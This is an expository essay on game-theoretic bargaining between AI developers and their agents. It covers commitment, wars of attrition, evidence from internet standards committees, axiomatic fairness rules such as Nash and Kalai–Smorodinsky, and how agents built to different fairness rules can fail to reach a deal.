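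*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) allows conditional commitments, so agents need not choose between making rigid demands and giving in to whoever commits first. One example is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. This program would take everything from an opponent that accepts any offer, and would resist one that demanded 70 per cent. Releasing an agent early is therefore not an advantage in itself.

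The same post describes how an agent that needs time to develop its own commitment can resist an early demand by closing the channel through which it would learn of the other agent's commitment. If the other agent knows the channel is closed, it has less reason to make a high demand, because the demand can't influence an agent that doesn't receive it. If both agents try this, however, they may end up with incompatible demands. The post offers a qualitative model and no experiments, so it is unknown how often real agents would manage this.

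A later mover may also know more. Torges expects present-day developers to be very unsure how different arrangements would affect them. Suppose B's developer knows that one of X and Z would give it 5 and the other 1, but can't tell which. A blind commitment to one of them would give it 3 on average, less than the 4 it would get from Y. A blind commitment gives A's developer 6 on average, the same as Y but with more risk, so neither developer benefits from rushing to commit in these conditions.

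Extra knowledge does not help a latecomer if the early mover guessed right and locked in its choice. B may understand every scheme perfectly and still have to choose between getting 1 and getting 0. To avoid this, a developer can commit early to part of its position and leave the rest open. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also includes this option. For instance, B could rule out any scheme that gives it less than 4 and choose among the others once it knows how much it would get from each.

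## Why a disputed split delays or blocks a shared standard

If neither developer has locked in a scheme, each can refuse the other's favourite and wait for its rival to give in. While they wait, neither gains from cooperation. How long they wait depends largely on the *distributional stakes*, the gap between a developer's payoff *a* under its own preferred standard and its payoff *b* under its rival's.

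Suppose two developers in identical positions are choosing between their two standards. Each gets 6 if both adopt its own standard and 4 if both adopt the rival's, so the stakes are 2. With a more lopsided pair of standards, each gets 8 under its own and 2 under the rival's, so the stakes are 6. The total is 10 in both cases, but the second dispute is much harder to end because each developer loses more by conceding.

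### Waiting for the other side to concede

Economists call this contest a *war of attrition*. Each side chooses how long to hold out, and the first to concede accepts its rival's standard. Waiting hurts both sides because later gains lose value at the discount rate *r*, here 10 per cent a year.

Neither side would stick to a concession date that its rival could predict. If A knew that B would concede in June, A would wait until then, and B would do better to concede at once. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side concedes at random, with the same small chance in every week that the dispute continues.

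Suppose A holds out a little longer instead of conceding. This postpones a payoff of *b*, which costs A *rb* a year. It also gives B more time to concede, which would bring A an extra *a* − *b*. If B concedes at a rate of *k* a year, that chance is worth *k*(*a* − *b*) a year. A is willing to randomise only if the cost and the benefit are equal, so

*k* = *rb* / (*a* − *b*).

The same holds for B. Either side may concede first, so the dispute ends at twice this rate, and the expected delay is (*a* − *b*) / (2*rb*).

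| | *a* = 6, *b* = 4 | *a* = 8, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's concession rate | 0.2 a year | 0.033 a year |
| Expected delay | 2.5 years | 15 years |
| Each side's expected payoff | 4 | 2 |
| Share of the total lost | 20% | 60% |

Each side expects a payoff of only *b*, because holding out must be as good as conceding at once. On average, the losses from delay cancel the gains from winning. If the two sides had tossed a coin at the start, each would have expected 5.

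A higher discount rate shortens the dispute but does not reduce the developers' losses. At 20 per cent a year, the expected delays halve to 1.25 and 7.5 years, but each year of delay costs more, so the developers lose the same share of the total.

The same method works for schemes X and Z, with payoffs of (10, 1) and (2, 5), even though A and B are in different positions. Each side concedes at a rate of *r*/4, the expected delay is 20 years, and the expected payoffs are (2, 1). Under Y they would have got (6, 4) immediately.

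The war-of-attrition model applies only if something prevents compromise. For example, the sides may have to choose between two incompatible designs, with no way for the winner to pay the loser. By contrast, in Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, two sides that know each other's payoffs settle at once because they can propose intermediate divisions.

### When delay improves the standard

Firms often settle compatibility standards in committees that seek consensus. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares such committees with a market in which one firm makes an irrevocable choice and hopes that others follow. In the paper's model, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. A hybrid, in which firms negotiate but can still commit on their own, does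 better than the committee. A unilateral commitment can therefore end a deadlock as well as shift the split in favor of the firm that makes it.

When the two sides are in identical positions, an immediate coin toss beats the committee in this model, as in the example above. But a coin is as likely to pick the worse standard as the better one, whereas a long argument might reveal which is better. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, a draft of an article published in 2012, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) worked out how much this possible advantage matters.

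In their model, each sponsor privately knows the quality of its own proposal, and a better standard raises both sides' payoffs in proportion. A sponsor that concedes gets a payoff that depends on the quality of its rival's proposal, not its own. Winning is worth more to a sponsor with a better proposal, so such sponsors hold out longer and the better proposal wins.

The loss from delay during this screening depends on vested interest, which Farrell and Simcoe define as the stakes divided by the loser's payoff, or (*a* − *b*)/*b*. It is 0.5 when the payoffs are in the ratio 6 to 4, and 3 when they are in the ratio 8 to 2. If each proposal's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give the following average quality for the chosen standard, discounted for delay.

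| How the parties choose | Payoffs 6 and 4 | Payoffs 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out until one side concedes | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Toss a coin at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hold out for a time, then toss a coin | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Pick the better proposal at once (ideal) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the stakes are small, holding out works better than choosing a standard by coin toss, because the weaker proposal drops out fairly soon. When the stakes are large, the wait for the better standard is too long to be worthwhile. In both cases, the parties do best if a neutral participant lets them argue for a limited time and then picks a proposal at random. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the best time to step in is after about 17 months when the stakes are small and 7 months when they are large. The neutral participant doesn't need to know which proposal is better. It could be a committee member with a casting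 vote, or a large customer that can start using one of the standards.

The screening works only if sponsors hold out because their proposals are better. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to have any standard, in which case holding out would favour the large firms' proposals. Larger stakes don't reliably encourage better design either. A sponsor that expects a long dispute has less to gain from improving its proposal, and reducing a strong vested interest can increase the incentive to improve.

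A standards group can also give up before a dispute is settled. Farrell and Simcoe's examples of vested interest include a 2006 press report that a standards group for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, had given up.

### Evidence from internet committees

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its early members were mostly academic and government researchers, but companies joined in large numbers during the 1990s as the internet became a business. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, a working paper published in 2012) uses this change to test whether larger commercial stakes slow agreement. For example, Microsoft and AOL both submitted proposals to a committee on instant messaging while they were fighting over that standard.

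Simcoe collected 2,601 proposals that IETF committees considered between 1993 and 2003. To approximate the stakes, he measured the share of organisations that had commercial internet addresses on each committee's mailing list, which he nicknamed the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He compared this share with the number of days between each proposal's first and final drafts.

A simple comparison could mislead, because commercial committees might also handle more complicated technology. Simcoe therefore used a second type of IETF document as a control. These "nonstandards" describe ideas or give advice, and they go through the same committees and publication process. The IETF doesn't endorse them as rules for products to follow, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If complexity or slow administration caused the delays, nonstandards should have slowed down too.

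In Simcoe's main comparison, of 773 standards and 393 nonstandards, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time standards took, relative to nonstandards. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months. The average standard took 774 days. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared documents within the same committee. It rose to 12.3 days, with much more uncertainty, when he allowed for the possibility that authors relabelled controversial proposals as nonstandards to avoid a dispute.

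The control group makes this stronger evidence than a plain correlation, but it can't rule out causes of delay that affect only standards. For example, companies may check a standard more carefully because their products will have to follow it. Commercial participation is also an indirect measure of the stakes. A second measure, based on the patents participants held, was not clearly related to the gap in delay between the two types of document.

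Another result fits the idea that disputes last longer when compromise is difficult. Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, relative to nonstandards. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to offer opponents, because they usually work on only one or two standards and can't trade patent licences or favours across committees. In his model, unlike a war of attrition, the parties can make concessions and the technology improves while they argue, so some delay is useful. Delay becomes excessive only if the parties disagree about the split and concessions are difficult to make.

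The study provides less evidence about disputes that block a standard entirely. Of the 2,601 proposals, 933 expired without publication. IETF participants told Simcoe that these were often failed standards, but the data don't show how many failed because of a dispute over who would gain.

### One chance to match

In a war of attrition, the parties can keep trying until one gives in, but if they have only one chance to choose the same standard, a dispute can prevent cooperation altogether. In the symmetric equilibrium of the one-shot game, each side picks its own favourite with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). They match 48 per cent of the time when the payoffs *a* and *b* are 6 and 4, and 32 per cent when the payoffs are 8 and 2.

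People can often beat such odds when one option stands out as what Schelling called a *focal point*. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested whether a focal point still works when the parties rank the options differently. In one game, two players separately choose between the Sears Tower, then Chicago's most famous skyscraper, and a less famous one. They get paid only if they choose the same building.

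In a game where two players tried to choose the same building, Crawford and colleagues found that 90 per cent of 60 subjects chose the Sears Tower when a match at either building paid both players $100. Only 60 per cent of 99 subjects chose it when a match at one building paid one player $101 and the other $100, with the amounts reversed at the other building. That one-dollar difference reduced the chance that two subjects drawn at random from the same group would match from about 82 per cent to 52 per cent, which is hardly better than tossing coins.

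The subjects could not talk to each other, and the instructions that Crawford and colleagues published asked them only to imagine playing. Real money might not have helped them coordinate. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the payoffs in similar games and found that larger ones improved coordination only when the two players' payoffs were equal. When the payoffs were unequal, coordination stayed close to the level that random choice in equilibrium would produce. In the equations, too, doubling both *a* and *b* changes neither the chance of a match nor the expected delay. Making a standard more valuable to everyone therefore doesn't, by itself, make a dispute over it easier to settle.

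The chance to try again matters more. With payoffs of $101 and $100, the war of attrition would last only about 18 days on average at a 10 per cent discount rate. Such a small difference in payoffs can prevent coordination when developers choose once without communicating, but it should cause little trouble when they can wait, see what the other has done and switch.

### Why a lasting agreement is worth a longer fight

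Krasner treated disputes over division and the danger of cheating as rival explanations for why states fail to cooperate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states usually face both problems. They must first agree on one of many possible treaties, then keep each other from breaking it.

In the first stage of Fearon's model, two states fight a war of attrition over which of two deals to adopt. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose, and each punishes cheating by ending cooperation for good. Political scientists had stressed that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because the threat of losing later gains deters cheating. Fearon found that caring about the future also makes it harder for them to agree on a deal.

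Parties that value future payoffs more tend to take longer to agree. Each side gains more by holding out if the winner will keep the better deal for many years and values those years highly. Each side also loses less by waiting if next year's payoffs count almost as much as this year's. In the example with payoffs of 8 and 2, cutting the discount rate from 10 to 5 per cent doubles the expected delay from 15 to 30 years.

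Fearon also considers states that suffer losses while they hold out, as they might in a trade war or an arms race. If the payoffs are yearly amounts and each side loses *c* every year until they agree, the expected delay becomes (*a* − *b*) / (2*r*(*b* + *c*)). With payoffs of 8 and 2 and a yearly loss of 2, it falls from 15 years to 7.5. The states are no better off, though, because their losses while holding out cancel the benefit of agreeing earlier. Each still expects only what it would get by conceding at once.

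The argument also applies to cooperation with an end date. If a message format will become obsolete on a known date and discounting is negligible, the war of attrition takes up, on average, a fraction (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*) of the format's useful life. This is 20 per cent for payoffs of 6 and 4, and 60 per cent for payoffs of 8 and 2. The expected delays are about 5 and 14 months for a format with two years of useful life, and two and six years for a format with ten.

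Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, so it leaves out some ways to avoid the fight. He acknowledges that states can usually divide an issue more finely, but suggests that governments may still behave as if they had few options, because winning support at home for each new offer is difficult.

### What carries over to AI developers

None of this evidence comes from AI developers, so its relevance depends on how closely their situation matches the models. Fearon's argument about enforcement applies well to them. Parties have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect that no deal will hold, and if only one deal would hold, the side that likes it less may as well accept it at once. They start to contest the split when several deals would hold. Readable code protects X, Y and Z alike, so solving the enforcement problem gives developers more deals to argue over.

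A developer that can replace its agent's protocol every few months gains less from winning any one dispute, so it should concede sooner. But if the two sides stop cooperating and start a new dispute whenever the current protocol expires, the end-date calculation applies each time. With payoffs of 8 and 2, they would still spend 60 per cent of the time without a shared protocol, spread over many short disputes instead of one long one.

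Updates save more if the agents keep cooperating while their developers argue. A and B could run Y for now and continue to negotiate about X and Z. This removes the waste because nobody has to give up cooperation to hold out. But it also makes Y the default, which gives an advantage to the side Y favours, so the dispute may shift to the choice of interim scheme.

Layering can also limit a dispute. The lower layers of internet standards carry data, and the higher layers support applications such as messaging. Simcoe found that commercial participation was most strongly linked to delay in the upper layers, where most new technology was appearing. Across the IETF's six technical areas, the estimates ranged from roughly zero to 11.7 days of delay per percentage point of commercial participation. Many of the lower-layer protocols were in place before companies arrived.

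AI developers could similarly agree early on how agents identify themselves, exchange messages and show each other their code, and leave the division of gains to a higher layer. A dispute between X and Z would then not stop agents from exchanging messages. But this separation works only if the lower layer doesn't rule out any scheme. Even then, A and B would get nothing from this game until they chose a scheme.

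Developers might also avoid choosing a single standard. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes two ways to do this: converters, which translate between standards, and "multi-homing", where a user or product works with several standards at once. Software agents seem well suited to both, since supporting a second protocol may need only extra code. A converter can translate between message formats, but converting a (10, 1) split into (2, 5) would change how much each side gets.

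Multi-homing has a similar limit. If only B's agent supports both X and Z, it is as exposed as B's accept-anything program was. If both agents support both schemes, they still have to pick one for each deal, and each may hold out for the one it prefers. This standoff might last milliseconds instead of years, but the loss also depends on how quickly the deal loses value. Two agents bidding for something that will be gone in a second could still lose most of its value.

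## Fair-division rules and the splits they choose

Two agents that both support X and Z could avoid a standoff by following the same rule for choosing between schemes. Nash (1950) proposed the best-known such rule in *The Bargaining Problem*. Bargaining solutions like this depend only on the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and disagreement point therefore get the same answer, even if they differ in other ways. Some critics think this is a mistake.

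Nash justified his rule for dividing a surplus by listing general properties, called *axioms*, that such a rule should have and proving that only one rule has them all. With this *axiomatic method*, the parties can debate principles instead of a single deal, before they know which side of a deal they will be on.

Nash counted lotteries as possible agreements, so A and B can agree to any lottery over X, Y and Z. The payoff numbers must therefore be set so that a certain payoff of 5 is exactly as good for a party as an even chance of 10 or 0.

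### What the axioms require

*Efficiency* requires the division to lie on the Pareto frontier. *Symmetry* requires both sides to get the same payoff if the problem looks the same from each side. Nash described symmetry as equal bargaining skill.

*Independence of units* means that recording A's payoffs in a different currency must not change which scheme the agents use. A's payoffs measure only A's preferences, so they don't give an exchange rate between A's units and B's.

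*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that if a rule picks Y from X, Y and Z, it still picks Y when Z turns out to be impossible. Nash argued that two parties who consider Y a fair bargain should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other options, and that they should still agree on Y once those options are gone.

*Monotonicity* means that better options should not hurt anyone. Under *strong monotonicity*, neither side ever loses when the set of options grows. The weaker *individual monotonicity* rules out a loss for A only if the new options leave B's best possible payoff unchanged, and a loss for B only if they leave A's unchanged.

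No rule satisfies all five, because Nash proved that only his rule satisfies the first four, and his rule violates monotonicity in both forms. The table shows how A and B would split the gains in their game under five well-known rules. A's gain over the disagreement point is *g* and B's is *h*. *G* and *H* are the largest gains A and B could each get from any deal acceptable to both, here 10 and 5.

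| Rule | What it makes as large as possible | Split (A, B) | Schemes used | Axioms it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | *g* × *h* | (6, 4) | Y | Monotonicity |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The smaller of *g*/*G* and *h*/*H* | (6.8, 3.4) | 20% X, 80% Y | Irrelevant alternatives, strong monotonicity |
| Egalitarian | The smaller of *g* and *h* | (4.4, 4.4) | 60% Y, 40% Z | Units, sometimes efficiency |
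| Utilitarian | *g* + *h* | (10, 1) | X | Units, monotonicity |
| Relative utilitarian | *g*/*G* + *h*/*H* | (6, 4) | Y | Irrelevant alternatives, monotonicity |

Much of the disagreement between the rules depends on A and B being able to mix schemes by lottery. If they can't, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules also pick Y, and only the utilitarian rule still picks X.

### Nash's rule: the largest product

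The product of the gains is 10 under X, 24 under Y and 10 under Z, and every mixture gives less than 24. Nash's proof that his axioms lead to this answer has four steps, which work as follows for A and B:

1. Divide A's payoffs by 6 and B's by 4, so that Y becomes (1, 1). Independence of units allows this. X becomes about (1.67, 0.25) and Z about (0.33, 1.25).
2. Check the totals. Y now adds up to 2, X to about 1.92 and Z to about 1.58, so no mixture adds up to more than 2.
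3. Imagine a larger problem that includes every division with a total of up to 2. It looks the same from both sides, so symmetry and efficiency require (1, 1).
4. Remove the imaginary options. Since (1, 1) is still available, independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps it as the answer. In the original units, this is (6, 4).

The second step works in every problem of this kind. If some division had a rescaled total above 2, mixing a little of it into (1, 1) would give a larger product, so (1, 1) would not have been the maximum.

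Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, proved that individual rationality, the requirement that both sides gain from the deal, can replace the efficiency axiom. Together with the other three axioms, it still leads to Nash's rule.

The best argument for using this rule between strangers is that it predicts what they would get by bargaining. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also derived his solution from a model of the negotiation. In a later version that Kıbrıs describes, each player names the payoff they want. If the demands are incompatible, the players usually get the disagreement payoffs but have a small chance of getting their demands anyway. As that chance shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches Nash's division. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, A and B's split also approaches Nash's division, (6, 4), as they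 become more patient, whoever goes first. A patient developer would therefore gain little by rejecting the rule and bargaining instead.

The main argument against it is that an improvement meant to help one side can hurt that side. Suppose a redesign raises B's payoff under X from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else. The product under X becomes 30, so the rule switches from Y to X. B's payoff then falls from 4 to 3, which would give B's developer a reason to block the redesign.

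Nash's rule also gives less to a party that dislikes risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. When both are neutral about risk, the rule sets the tariff at one half. If the candidate is instead averse to risk, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to one third. If small firms are more afraid of losing a deal than large ones, the rule would favour large firms. That split may be an accurate forecast of how they would bargain, but it is harder to defend as fair.

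### Kalai–Smorodinsky: the same share of each side's best

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity and proved that only one rule, different from Nash's, satisfies the new set of axioms. It gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain. A can gain at most 10 and B at most 5, and the rule picks (6.8, 3.4), which gives each side 68 per cent of its maximum.

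The proof, which Kıbrıs sets out for two parties, starts by rescaling the payoffs so that each side's best is 1. The rule then gives A and B 0.68 each. The next step uses a smaller problem whose only options are that division, no deal, either side getting 1 while the other gets nothing, and mixtures of these. This problem is symmetric, so its solution must be (0.68, 0.68). Restoring the remaining options leaves each side's best at 1, so by individual monotonicity neither side can get less than 0.68. Since (0.68, 0.68) is efficient, neither can get more without the other getting less than 0.68.

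Under this rule, both sides gain from the redesign of X. When B's payoff under X rises from 1 to 3, the split moves from (6.8, 3.4) to about (7.3, 3.7). The rule is also easy to explain to a user, because each side gives up the same proportion of what it could have had.

However, a side's best payoff can come from a scheme that the agents will never use. The answer here mixes X and Y and never uses Z, but removing Z would still lower B's best payoff from 5 to 4 and move the split to about (7.4, 3.0), which leaves B worse off. The example also shows that the rule lacks strong monotonicity, since adding Z to X and Y reduces A's payoff from 7.4 to 6.8. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists this rule as one under which no increase in payoffs makes anyone worse off, but a side has that guarantee only when the other side's best payoff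 stays the same.

Strangers who adopt this rule would therefore have to agree on which schemes count as possible, including ones that neither expects to use.

### Equal gains and the largest total

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules require comparing A's units directly with B's. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, distinguishes two purposes for such comparisons: making the total as large as possible, as the utilitarian rule does, and sharing it equitably, as the egalitarian rule does.

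The economist Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that the egalitarian rule follows from strong monotonicity, symmetry, a weak form of efficiency, and a requirement that adding a constant to one side's payoffs must not change the outcome. Strong monotonicity is the best reason for strangers to choose the rule, because it ensures that no developer loses when someone invents a better scheme. Developers would therefore have no reason to hide or obstruct one.

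The rule can be wasteful when there are few options. If X is the only scheme, equal gains mean (1, 1), so A gives up 9 without benefiting B. Stastny and colleagues avoid this by considering only efficient outcomes, so their version picks (10, 1). But their version violates strong monotonicity, because A gets 10 when X is the only scheme and only 4.4 when Y and Z are also available.

The utilitarian rule picks X, where B gets only 1. The case for it is stronger when the parties expect to swap roles. If A and B each spend half their time in each position, each averages 5.5 under X, 5 under Y, 3.5 under Z and 4.4 under the egalitarian rule. Two strangers who don't know which position they will hold could therefore both prefer X as a standing policy. A developer whose agents nearly always end up in B's position would not get this benefit.

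Kıbrıs notes that the utilitarian rule ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave a party worse off than with no deal. Restricting the choice to deals that both sides prefer to disagreement solves that problem, but the rule would still violate monotonicity. If Y improved from (6, 4) to (7, 5), its total would rise to 12, the rule would switch from X to Y, and A would get 7 instead of 10.

The two rules give opposite answers but are closely related mathematically. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* proves that only the utilitarian rule, restricted to deals that both sides accept, satisfies a certain set of axioms. One of those axioms requires efficiency only when both sides can get their best payoffs at once. If it is replaced with a weak general efficiency requirement, the egalitarian rule is the only other rule that satisfies the axioms.

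The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both need an agreed unit. If B switches to a currency worth half as much, its payoffs become 2, 8 and 10. The utilitarian totals are then 12, 14 and 12, so that rule picks Y instead of X. The egalitarian rule picks a mixture of 20 per cent X and 80 per cent Y, the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky mixture. Both rules now match their unit-free versions because each side's best payoff happens to be 10.

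Money can serve as a common unit if both sides are firms that care only about profit. It works less well when one agent is saving a company a few dollars and the other is trying to get a patient an earlier appointment.

### Relative utilitarianism: rescale, then add

Relative utilitarianism makes this rescaling part of the rule. It sets each side's disagreement payoff to 0 and its best payoff to 1, then picks the option with the largest sum. X scores 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, Y scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and Z scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the rule picks Y.

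Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, derives this rule from six axioms and lists earlier derivations. His own argument considers an arbitrator who has one indivisible item to give to one of two people. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both recommend a coin flip. But either result gives the item to just one person, and in the standard theory of rational choice, a lottery cannot be better than all of its possible results.

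Two of Peitler's axioms express this idea. Under the first, an option that is best when lotteries are unavailable must still be among the best when they are allowed. Under the second, any lottery between two equally good options is just as good as either. The other four axioms are efficiency, independence of units, a weak form of symmetry, and a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives that applies only when each side's best payoff stays the same.

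A and B's numbers illustrate his proof. After rescaling, X is (1, 0.2), Y is (0.6, 0.8) and Z is (0.2, 1). The proof starts with an imaginary game in which the only efficient options are (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). Both add up to 1.4, and by symmetry the rule must treat them as equally good. The two lottery axioms then make every mixture of them equally good too, including Y. X and Z add up to only 1.2, so they are not among these mixtures. Removing the imaginary options leaves each side's best at 1, so the rule must choose Y, the only one of the best options still available.

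In a thought experiment, Peitler supposes that the device performing the lottery destroys the item with some probability. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would still choose the lottery if the device destroyed the item 99 per cent of the time, because they rank a tiny equal chance for each person above giving the item to one of them. Relative utilitarianism would reject the lottery if there were any chance of destroying the item. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that it decides clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. This is weak support, because a legal claim can be right or wrong, unlike a choice between X and Z.

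Some philosophers and economists reply that an equal chance is valuable in itself. Peitler answers that people like coin flips for reasons the theory sets aside: they enjoy being treated alike in public, they need a way to break ties, or they suspect the arbitrator of bias. Strangers may well have the last two reasons. In the dispute over communication formats, where one side gets 5 and the other 3 under either format, relative utilitarianism rates the formats equally good. Two programs following the rule could still choose different formats, so the standard would also need a tie-breaker. The obvious one would be a shared coin flip, which Peitler's theory permits.

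The rule's choice can also change when a scheme is added, even if the new scheme isn't chosen. Suppose a new scheme W gives A 40 and B nothing. A's best payoff rises to 40, so A's gains from the other schemes shrink on the new scale. The scores become 0.45 for X, 0.95 for Y, 1.05 for Z and 1 for W. Adding W, the best scheme for A, therefore switches the rule's choice from Y to Z and lowers A's payoff from 6 to 2. The redesign of X that hurt B under Nash's rule also hurts B here.

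### A program that carries a rule

In the folk theorem, the programs contained a fixed target for one particular game. A program could instead contain a fairness rule and compute the target afresh in each game. Two developers would then have to agree on a rule once, instead of negotiating every deal. With the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the program would work like this:

1. Read the payoff table and the disagreement point, and compute the chosen division and the mixture of schemes that produces it.
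2. Check whether the other program applies the same rule to the same inputs and then plays its part.
3. If it does, read a shared random number between 0 and 1. Play X if the number is below 0.2 and Y otherwise.
4. If it does not, make the random choice that holds the other player to its minimax value.

Two such programs are in equilibrium for the same reason as in Tennenholtz's proof. A gets 6.8 on average by keeping the program and at most about 1.3 by switching to one that fails the check. B gets 3.4 by keeping it and at most about 0.7 by switching. The same design works for all five rules, because each gives both sides more than their minimax values. The utilitarian rule leaves the smallest margin, since B gets only 1 by keeping the program, compared with at most about 0.7 by switching. Enforcement therefore doesn't favour one rule over another. Agents with different rules would punish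 each other even if both rules were reasonable.

The second step is harder than comparing texts because two developers might write the same rule in different code. They could put the rule in a small published module that both agents include. Each program would compare the two copies of the module and check that the other program's move depends only on the module's output. That last check is realistic for short programs but much harder for a neural network, which might contain the module and ignore its output.

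Stastny and colleagues built learning agents along similar lines. The researchers define a norm as a way of behaving, a test for departures from it, and a punishment. Their agents learn a joint policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and switch to a punishing policy when the other agent departs from the joint one. The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, agents with the same welfare function generally cooperated. In two games with an unequal split, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together. This suggests that agents that have never met can largely coordinate by sharing a rule. But these agents watched each other's behaviour over many rounds instead of reading each other's code, and the experiments used utilitarian and inequality-averse welfare functions, not the Nash or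 Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

The agents also knew each other's rewards, which Stastny and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. Even honest differences in payoff estimates can lead the programs to choose different schemes. Suppose A's program uses 12 as its payoff from X, while B's program still uses 10 for that payoff. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A's program would play X when the random number is below about 0.27, and B's when it is below 0.2, so they would choose different schemes in about 7 per cent of dealings. A strict check in the second step would be worse, because it would treat the different inputs as a violation and punish every time. The programs therefore need to agree on one payoff table before they apply the rule, which gives each developer a chance to misstate its numbers.

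Peitler designed a protocol that lets an arbitrator test such claims without knowing the payoffs. Each party proposes a scheme and states its value to everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. If two parties make different proposals, the one with the higher total claimed value goes to a vote. A party that votes no wins the right to choose any scheme, with a probability equal to the value the proposal claimed for that party; otherwise there is no deal. Suppose A proposes X and claims it is worth 0.6 to B, when its true value to B is 0.2. B does better to vote no and take a 60 per cent chance of Z. A's proposal therefore fails, and A would have done better with Y. The protocol still requires the parties to know each other's payoffs.

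Shared randomness matters most for the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, which use mixtures in this game. Nash's rule needs shared randomness in other games, such as the dispute over formats, where its solution is an even coin flip.

The programs must also use the same disagreement point. In A and B's game, one developer might use (0, 0), the result of a mismatch, and the other the minimax values of about (1.3, 0.7). Under the egalitarian rule, the first point gives a split of (4.4, 4.4) and the second gives about (4.9, 4.3). One program would play Y with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.72, so they would mismatch in about 12 per cent of dealings. Nash's rule picks Y with either disagreement point.

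## When agents are built to different ideas of fairness

Developers who choose different fairness rules can end up with no deal, which is a bigger problem than mismatched inputs. Suppose A's developer builds its agent to maximise the total payoff, and B's developer builds its agent to follow Nash's rule. A's agent plays X, B's plays Y, and both sides get nothing. Each developer could justify its rule to an outsider, but each would have done better under the other's rule than with no deal.

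Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. It arises when developers separately train agents to maximise different welfare functions, which are formulas that score an outcome for the whole group, such as the sum or the minimum of the payoffs. It differs from defection because A gains nothing by playing X when B plays Y, whereas a programmer who closes disk space while the other opens gets 4 instead of 3. It also differs from pure miscoordination, such as when two agents fail to pick the same radio channel but neither cares which one they use. Either of those agents can switch without losing anything, whereas A and B each give something up by switching.

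A developer can't justify every demand with a fairness rule. Stastny and colleagues expect a welfare function to be impartial, meaning that its score doesn't depend on which side gets which payoff. If A's and B's payoffs are in a common unit, an impartial function gives Z's (2, 5) the same score as (5, 2). Y's (6, 4) is better than (5, 2) for both sides, so the function can't rank Z above Y. A developer that insists on Z is pursuing its own interest, while X and Y each follow from a fairness rule.

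Normative disagreement is mainly a problem in asymmetric games. In the dispute over communication formats, the two sides are in symmetric positions, so a shared coin toss is acceptable under every impartial rule. X and Y are not symmetric in this way.

### Fair agents that clash

Clifton's 2020 post explains how developers could create this problem without noticing. In its model, each developer deploys a learning algorithm that acts on the developer's behalf indefinitely. Many combinations of algorithms are equilibria, for the same reason as in the folk theorem. Two teams could each train a population of agents until it settled into a stable and reasonable way of cooperating. Each team's tests would show its agents were fair, but agents from the two populations could still do badly together.

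Clifton's example is a lopsided version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both lose heavily if neither does. If the players take turns giving way, player 1 averages 1.75 and player 2 averages 0.5. They could equalise their payoffs if player 1 gave way twelve times for every seven times player 2 did. Player 2 might claim a larger share because it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it. Agents trained for different arrangements would sometimes both refuse to give way.

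Developers therefore can't establish that an agent is safe by testing it alone. Clifton suggests they could build one agent together, agree on a compatible set of agents, or at least agree on a bargaining procedure for the most dangerous encounters. One reader of the post objected that developers who could coordinate this well could also make sure their agents knew who their partners were, which would largely remove the problem. Another replied that agents may know a lot about their partners and still fail to coordinate, because developers can agree on only a few of the situations their agents will meet.

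Agents that agree on what is fair could still disagree about facts. Suppose the target of a threat loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It should give in only if it thinks the chance that the threat will be carried out is above 20 per cent. If the target's estimate is 10 per cent but the threatener believes it is 30 per cent, the threatener may commit to the threat, and the target will then refuse to give in. Clifton argues that developers would need a shared way of forming such estimates as well as a shared welfare function.

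### Experiments with rival rules

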